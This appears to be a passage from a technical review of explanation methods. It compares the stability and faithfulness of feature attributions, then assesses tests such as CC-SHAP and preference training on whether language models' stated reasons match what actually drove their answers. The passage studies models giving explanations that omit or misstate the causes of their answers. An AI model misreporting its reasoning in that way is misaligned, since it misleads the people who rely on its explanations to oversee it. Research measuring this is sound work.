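| Correct | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Shuffled | 6, 2, 10, 4, 8 | 8 | −0.4 |
| Half as steep | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Flat | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 2 | −3 |

A score based on the largest step correctly rejects the shuffled curve. But it ranks the flat and half-steep curves above the correct one, and it is the same for the correct curve as for the reversed one, which is the worst of the five. Selbæk and Hammer did not test smooth errors like these. An explainer is much more likely to make such errors than to shuffle its output, since regularisation in LIME shrinks slopes and heavy smoothing flattens them.

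They acknowledge a related limitation, which is that damaging the attributions before turning them into curves might have ranked the scores differently.

Yin and colleagues' results for language classifiers fit the same pattern. Apparently, a stability score can be used to distinguish explainers that return noise from those that return something better, but not to rank the better ones.

### Stability and human judgement

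Another possible test is whether people consider an explanation good. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model withhold a prediction when it cannot explain it well. The paper's method, REX, trains a classifier to recognise low-quality explanations from their attributions, a faithfulness score and a stability score. The stability score measures how far the explanations for one prediction can differ, which is closer to repeatability.

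On five datasets they simulated the quality labels. An explanation counted as low-quality if it was among the 10% least faithful, among the 10% least stable, or implausible according to rules drawn from, for example, clinical guidelines. On a task of telling from brain signals whether someone was asleep, they measured how well different methods separated good explanations from bad ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation:

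| Information used | Separation |
|---|---|
| Stability score alone | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness score alone | 0.67 |
| Attributions, trained on plausibility labels | 0.76 |
| All of these (REX) | 0.77 |

The stability score did badly even though the labels were partly made from it. Even if stability has nothing to do with faithfulness or plausibility, the score should reach 0.5 + 0.05/q, where q is the share of explanations that are low-quality, because it identifies the least stable 10%. With q = 0.3 that is 0.67. The observed 0.57 matches an otherwise uninformative score at q = 0.71. So unless more than about 70% of the explanations were low-quality, stability gave no useful information about the other two criteria on this task.

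Stradiotti and colleagues also had five people rate each of 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot in football. REX separated the explanations people liked from those they didn't with a score of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative. But REX combines stability with other measures, and the published comparison doesn't include stability alone, so it doesn't show whether stability contributed to the result.

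Even a strong link would have been evidence of plausibility, not correctness, because the raters could judge whether it made sense for the distance to the goal to matter but not whether the model had used it.

### Disagreement among measures of faithfulness

A weak correlation between stability and faithfulness could also come from noise in the faithfulness measure. In the MetaQuantus experiment on ImageNet, the faithfulness correlation metric ranked only 34% of the explainers the same way after a minor change, and random ranking of the three explainers would give 33%. A measure that noisy, at least on single photographs, could hide a strong relationship between stability and faithfulness.

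Infidelity failed differently in Selbæk and Hammer's experiment, rating the shuffled explanation better than the intact one about 65% of the time. They suggest that infidelity mostly tests the sizes of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Mismatched units may be another cause, since their curves give contributions, whereas infidelity with small random changes requires weights. They also cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures gave wrong results even on transparent models with known answers.

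*DocXEval*, which tested 13 explainers on four models and eight document datasets, reports moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness measures. It considers two others unsuitable for its experiments because infidelity gave nearly the same value to almost every explainer, and monotonicity, which can only be 0 or 1, was nearly always 0.

Its rankings also support stability as a sign of faithfulness more than most of the evidence above does. The four most stable explainers were attention rollout, raw attention, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and all but attention rollout were also among the four most faithful. If the two rankings were unrelated, an overlap of three or more would occur about 5% of the time. Attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, was the most stable explainer but one of the two worst at concentrating its scores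 on a few features. An explanation that spreads its scores widely has less room to change when the input changes.

Measures can agree because they work in similar ways. Occlusion and feature ablation, two of the most faithful explainers in *DocXEval*, replace parts of the input with a baseline and record how the output changes. Most of the faithfulness measures do the same, with the same baselines, so they test these explainers against something close to what the explainers already compute.

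Other disagreements would remain even with perfect measurement. Three common measures are infidelity, sufficiency (whether the selected features alone keep the prediction) and comprehensiveness (whether removing them changes it). Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income and a steady job, and also anyone with large savings and a guarantor. An applicant has all four. One explanation of the approval names income and job, and another names income and savings.

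| Explanation | Decision with only these two features | Decision without them |
|---|---|---|
| Income and job | Approved | Approved |
| Income and savings | Rejected | Rejected |

The first explanation scores higher on sufficiency because income and a job are enough for approval. The second scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing income and savings blocks both routes to approval. A stability score that was always higher for the first explanation would appear to track faithfulness very well when measured by sufficiency and very poorly when measured by comprehensiveness.

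Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who picks a faithfulness measure has to justify the choice. They break each of eight measures into three decisions: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The explanation's form, the rules that govern it or its purpose can justify these decisions. Under US credit rules, for instance, a rejection notice must include every principal reason. A measure that checks only whether the named reasons would be enough for a rejection could miss an omission.

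By that standard, a claim about whether stability is associated with faithfulness is incomplete unless it includes the measure of faithfulness used and the reason that measure suits the user's question.

### What a weak correlation can show

Noise in either measure weakens a correlation. If the true correlation is r, the expected result is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\,\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how well each correlates with itself when repeated. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, an experimenter would observe only about 0.29.

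Selbæk and Hammer's 0.035 probably reflects a near absence of any relationship between stability and faithfulness among their four explainers, rather than noise. Their R² was reliable enough to reveal moderate relationships in the same comparison, correlating at 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity. Max-sensitivity doesn't seem very noisy either, at least on images, where it ranked explainers the same way 93% of the time after minor changes.

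That result may not carry over to other sets of explainers. For example, KernelSHAP becomes both more repeatable and more accurate as the number of samples rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, so self-consistency and correctness have a rank correlation of 1 across these three settings. Adding a constant explainer with larger errors than any of them lowers the correlation to −0.2, because it ranks first on self-consistency and last on correctness. A user who only wants to choose the number of KernelSHAP samples can still rely on repeatability.

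A strong correlation between stability and faithfulness would need to be interpreted with the same care. Smooth models tend to make explainers more stable, and they may also be easier to explain faithfully. Pooling smooth and rough models could therefore produce a high correlation even if stability did not help in choosing an explainer for a given model.

These comparisons between explainers also don't show whether an explainer's unstable explanations are less trustworthy than its stable ones, which matters to a loan officer who has only one explainer. To test this, researchers can keep the explainer and the model fixed and check whether the applicants with the least stable attributions also have the largest attribution errors. The best test would use a model with known attributions and sharp changes in behaviour, so that even correct attributions are unstable for some applicants.

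## Consistency tests for explanations that language models give of themselves

A language model can explain its answers in words. If a lender asks a model whether to approve an applicant and then asks why, it might reply, "Because the applicant has a steady job." But the model may have answered for some other reason, so researchers use attributions to check whether the answer and the stated reason depend on the same words of the prompt. This is also a self-consistency test, but it compares attributions for two outputs of one model.

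### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-Consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a version called CC-SHAP. It works for explanations given after the answer and for chains of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning first:

1. Compute the Shapley value of every token in the question (a token is a word or part of one) for the model's answer.
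2. Compute the Shapley values of the same tokens for each token of the explanation.
3. Divide each set of values by the sum of their absolute sizes.
4. Average the explanation's results over its tokens, and do the same for an answer longer than one token.
5. Take the cosine similarity of the two averages.

In symbols, with T output tokens,

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^{(t)}, \qquad \text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\big(c^{\text{answer}},\, c^{\text{explanation}}\big)$$

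The score is 1 if the question's tokens contribute in the same proportions to both outputs and −1 if they contribute in opposite ways.

Suppose the applicant's income, years in the job and missed payment contribute (6, 4, −3) to the answer, or (0.46, 0.31, −0.23) after step 3. The explanation is "steady job", and the same inputs contribute (1, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 0) to its two tokens. These normalize to (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which average to (0.375, 0.625, 0). The score is 0.83, although the missed payment had no influence on the explanation.

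Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, from GPT-2 to Falcon 40B, on five tasks with 100 examples each. On the three tasks in their main comparison, average scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tended to score higher than the base versions, and scores had no clear relationship with model size.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Most other tests of a model's stated reasons edit the prompt or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. One adds a suggested answer to the prompt, and the explanation fails if it doesn't mention a suggestion that changed the model's answer. Another replaces the chain of thought with dots, and the chain fails if the answer stays the same.

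Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because the tests use only the model's outputs. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if different internal processes produced them, perhaps with no shared parameters. Agreement is necessary for faithfulness, but not sufficient. Parcalabescu and Frank apply the same argument to CC-SHAP, which they call only a step towards measuring faithfulness.

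The tests can give very different results for the same model. When Llama 2 7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of its explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 100% on two chain-of-thought tests and 0% on three others. Its answers hardly changed after edits, so it passed the tests that require the answer to stay the same and failed those that require it to change.

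The argument is convincing about explanations that pass. It is less convincing about those that fail. If a suggestion changed the answer and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation has omitted a cause of the answer, and that is a lack of faithfulness whatever happened inside the model. (Some failures are still debatable. An inserted word can make the model rely on a different part of the input, which the explanation may then correctly name.)

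CC-SHAP's own condition, that the question's tokens contribute similarly to answer and explanation, isn't strictly necessary either. Suppose the answer depends only on income, so its contributions are (1, 0, 0), and the model gives one of two explanations:

| Explanation | Plausible contributions to it | True? | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I ignored the income." | (1, 0, 0) | No | 1 |
| "I used the income and ignored the job and the missed payment." | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | Yes | 0.58 |

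The true explanation scores lower because the model has to read all three features to mention them. CC-SHAP measures which words influenced the explanation, not the explanation's meaning. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this an advantage because nobody has to interpret the text, but it also means that a false statement about the right word can pass the test.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found that most of the vision-language models they tested were less self-consistent than text-only models, and that images contributed more to the models' explanations than to their answers. This difference in the images' contribution may be partly legitimate, since describing a picture can require more information from it than answering a question about it.

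A forerunner of CC-SHAP has the same limitation. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) computes the cosine similarity between the Integrated Gradients attributions for the answer and those for the explanation. He gives the example of two models that each receive a pair of numbers, where one returns the second number and the other returns 1 if the second number is nonzero and −1 otherwise. Their attributions match because both depend only on the second number, although they compute different things. He nevertheless conjectures that similar attributions across a large set of difficult tasks would imply faithfulness, because he sees no obvious counterexample. One counterexample would be a model that always mentioned the right feature but misstated its effect.

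### Errors on both sides

The same method produces the attributions for the answer and for the explanation, so an error that appears in both inflates their agreement. Suppose the answer depends only on the first of three words and the explanation only on the second. The correct attributions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0. If the method wrongly gives the third word a score of 3 both times, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and the similarity rises to 0.9.

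Ambsdorf openly assumes that attribution methods are reliable and precise. This is a strong assumption for text, where these methods systematically favour certain types and positions of words. A useful control would be to compute attributions for an unrelated continuation of the same prompt. If they agree with the answer's attributions about as well as the explanation's do, we learn little about the explanation from its agreement with the answer.

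CC-SHAP also leaves out the words the model has already written, which can matter as much as the question. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) computed attributions for each token in a model's short answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%.

Step 3 removes information about how much the question contributed in total. If the applicant's features contributed only (0.06, 0.04, −0.03) to the explanation and nearly everything else came from the answer the model had just given, CC-SHAP would still be 1, even though the model could have made up a reason to suit its answer while hardly using the application.

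### The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, which contains 428,000 explanations and over 85,000 decisions from two Llama models on four multiple-choice datasets. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so scoring all the explanations one after another would take more than three years. The paper replaces SHAP with two faster methods, LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG), which computes Integrated Gradients at a layer of the network.

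The models gave five explanations for each answer. Admoni and colleagues compared each explanation's attributions with the answer's, using both cosine similarity and Spearman's rank correlation. These are average scores for the worst, the mean and the best of the five, for Llama 3.1 8B on a commonsense dataset (ECQA) and a science dataset (ARC-Easy):

| Dataset and method | Cosine: worst / mean / best | Rank correlation: worst / mean / best |
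|---|---|---|
| ECQA, LIME | 0.077 / 0.082 / 0.087 | 0.051 / 0.185 / 0.318 |
| ECQA, LIG | 0.014 / 0.017 / 0.020 | 0.338 / 0.417 / 0.491 |
| ARC-Easy, LIME | 0.133 / 0.142 / 0.150 | −0.011 / 0.124 / 0.258 |
| ARC-Easy, LIG | 0.015 / 0.018 / 0.021 | 0.388 / 0.464 / 0.534 |

Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separates the best explanations from the worst more clearly than cosine similarity, which barely distinguishes them. But noise can also produce a gap between the best and the worst. If five explanations ranked 75 words at random, their highest and lowest correlations with the answer's ranking would differ by about 0.27 on average, the same as the gap for LIME on ECQA.

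The evidence would be better if different attribution methods preferred the same explanations. On 10,880 ECQA questions, LIME and LIG chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their agreement on the top three was about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but random rankings of five explanations would also give 20% and 60%. Either the two methods measure unrelated things, or at least one of them is mostly noise at this level of detail. Scoring the same explanations twice with LIME would help show which.

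They also report that self-consistency is largely independent of whether the answers are correct. The mean rank correlation differed by at most 0.011 between right and wrong answers on any dataset. This is not evidence about whether the explanations were correct. A model can faithfully explain a wrong answer, so even a perfect measure of faithfulness might show no relationship with accuracy.

### Training for agreement

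Admoni and colleagues then tried to make the models more self-consistent. For each question, they took the explanations with the highest and lowest rank correlation and trained the model to favour the better one, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, the mean rank correlation under LIME rose from 0.182 to 0.206. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered it to 0.107. DPO changed accuracy by no more than 1.5%, and the gains carried over to other datasets. Qwen2.5 7B barely improved, with its worst explanations going from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

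The gains mostly did not carry over between attribution methods. A model trained to be self-consistent according to LIME was not reliably more self-consistent according to LIG or KernelSHAP. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. They reject the idea that training exploited quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved, though they had not trained for it. But they computed cosine similarity from the same attributions as the score they trained for, so a quirk of LIME could raise both. The improvement on new questions suggests that the models learned something systematic, but it doesn't show that their explanations became more faithful.

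*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds training explanations from the word that an attribution method identifies as most influential. It calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because no true explanations are available. A model trained on them also learns any errors in the attributions.

### Tests in which one explanation should win

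Ambsdorf checked his score on a model with separate parts for answering and explaining. He removed inputs that let the explaining part bypass the answering part, which should have made the explanations more faithful. On one dataset, the score rose as expected for the text but not for the images. On the other dataset, it rose for neither.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of explanations by editing facts stored in a model. For example, one copy of the model is edited to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first copy. A good test should score that explanation higher than "she is a lawyer" for the first copy.

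CC-SHAP gave the faithful explanation the higher score on 54–60% of these fact-checking questions, where guessing would give 50%. This may be because both explanations name Rihanna and deny that she is a singer, so mostly the same words in the question probably influence both. CC-SHAP's results on an analogy task ranged from 32% to 94%, but the edits there often seem to have failed, so even the 94% is hard to interpret. None of the seven tests in the comparison beat chance on every task and model.

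### Whether the tests agree

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that improves on one test also improves on the others. They used six tests: CC-SHAP, four that corrupt the chain of thought, and one that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on each test except CC-SHAP, which was too slow to train on.

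Training on one of the four corruption tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. If the tests were unrelated, one would expect about 72. Some tests seemed to conflict. In 8 of 12 cases, models that learned to react to mistakes in their reasoning got worse at giving the same answer after a harmless paraphrase.

CC-SHAP rose in 53 of the 59 training runs that Sun and colleagues counted, usually by less than 0.05. (One listed gain of 0.101 would take the score above its maximum of 1, so it is probably a misprint.) The increases could mean that the tests measure something in common, or they could be a general effect of training, since accuracy rose in every run on one of the two datasets. Training a model on randomly chosen pairs of explanations would help distinguish these possibilities. Sun and colleagues say they measured agreement among the tests and did not verify that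 any of them is valid.

The scores before training show that a single value means little. They ranged from 0.64 to 0.98, far above the 2023 scores. Llama 3.1 8B had a CC-SHAP of 0.82 on one dataset, whereas Admoni and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.08 and 0.02 for the same model on ECQA. The studies used different questions, attribution methods and kinds of explanation, any of which could account for the differences.

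*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recommends treating the tests as related but not interchangeable. It also cites evidence that unlearning irrelevant text can substantially change scores on the unlearning test. *Position* (2026) similarly describes tests of chains of thought as forms of self-consistency, but proposes using them as training objectives. Admoni and colleagues' gains did not carry over, which is a reason for caution about that proposal.

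### Newer tests

Some newer tests examine what an explanation says. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) ask models questions that require an intermediate step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. They take the director's name from the model's explanation and look for it in the model's internal activations, using a tool that translates activations into words. When the model's answer was correct, they found the name 69% of the time in Gemma 2 27B and 51% in Mistral 7B. An explanation that named the wrong director could pass CC-SHAP, because the words in the question that influenced the answer might also influence the explanation, but it should fail this test. However, finding a name in the activations doesn't prove that the model used it, and the translation can miss a name that is there.

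*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and reports that explanations do help. This test comes closer to what a loan officer needs. The explanation "I ignored the income" would fail it if the model did use income, because the officer would wrongly expect the same decision at any income.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes outside information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, from the prompt and checks whether the answer depended on it. The model's explanation should mention the information if the answer depended on it and leave it out otherwise, so a model that always credits the user fails the test, as does one that never credits the user. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. An answer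 that changes after a removal might have changed anyway, so the experimenter has to run both versions of the prompt several times and compare how often each answer occurs.
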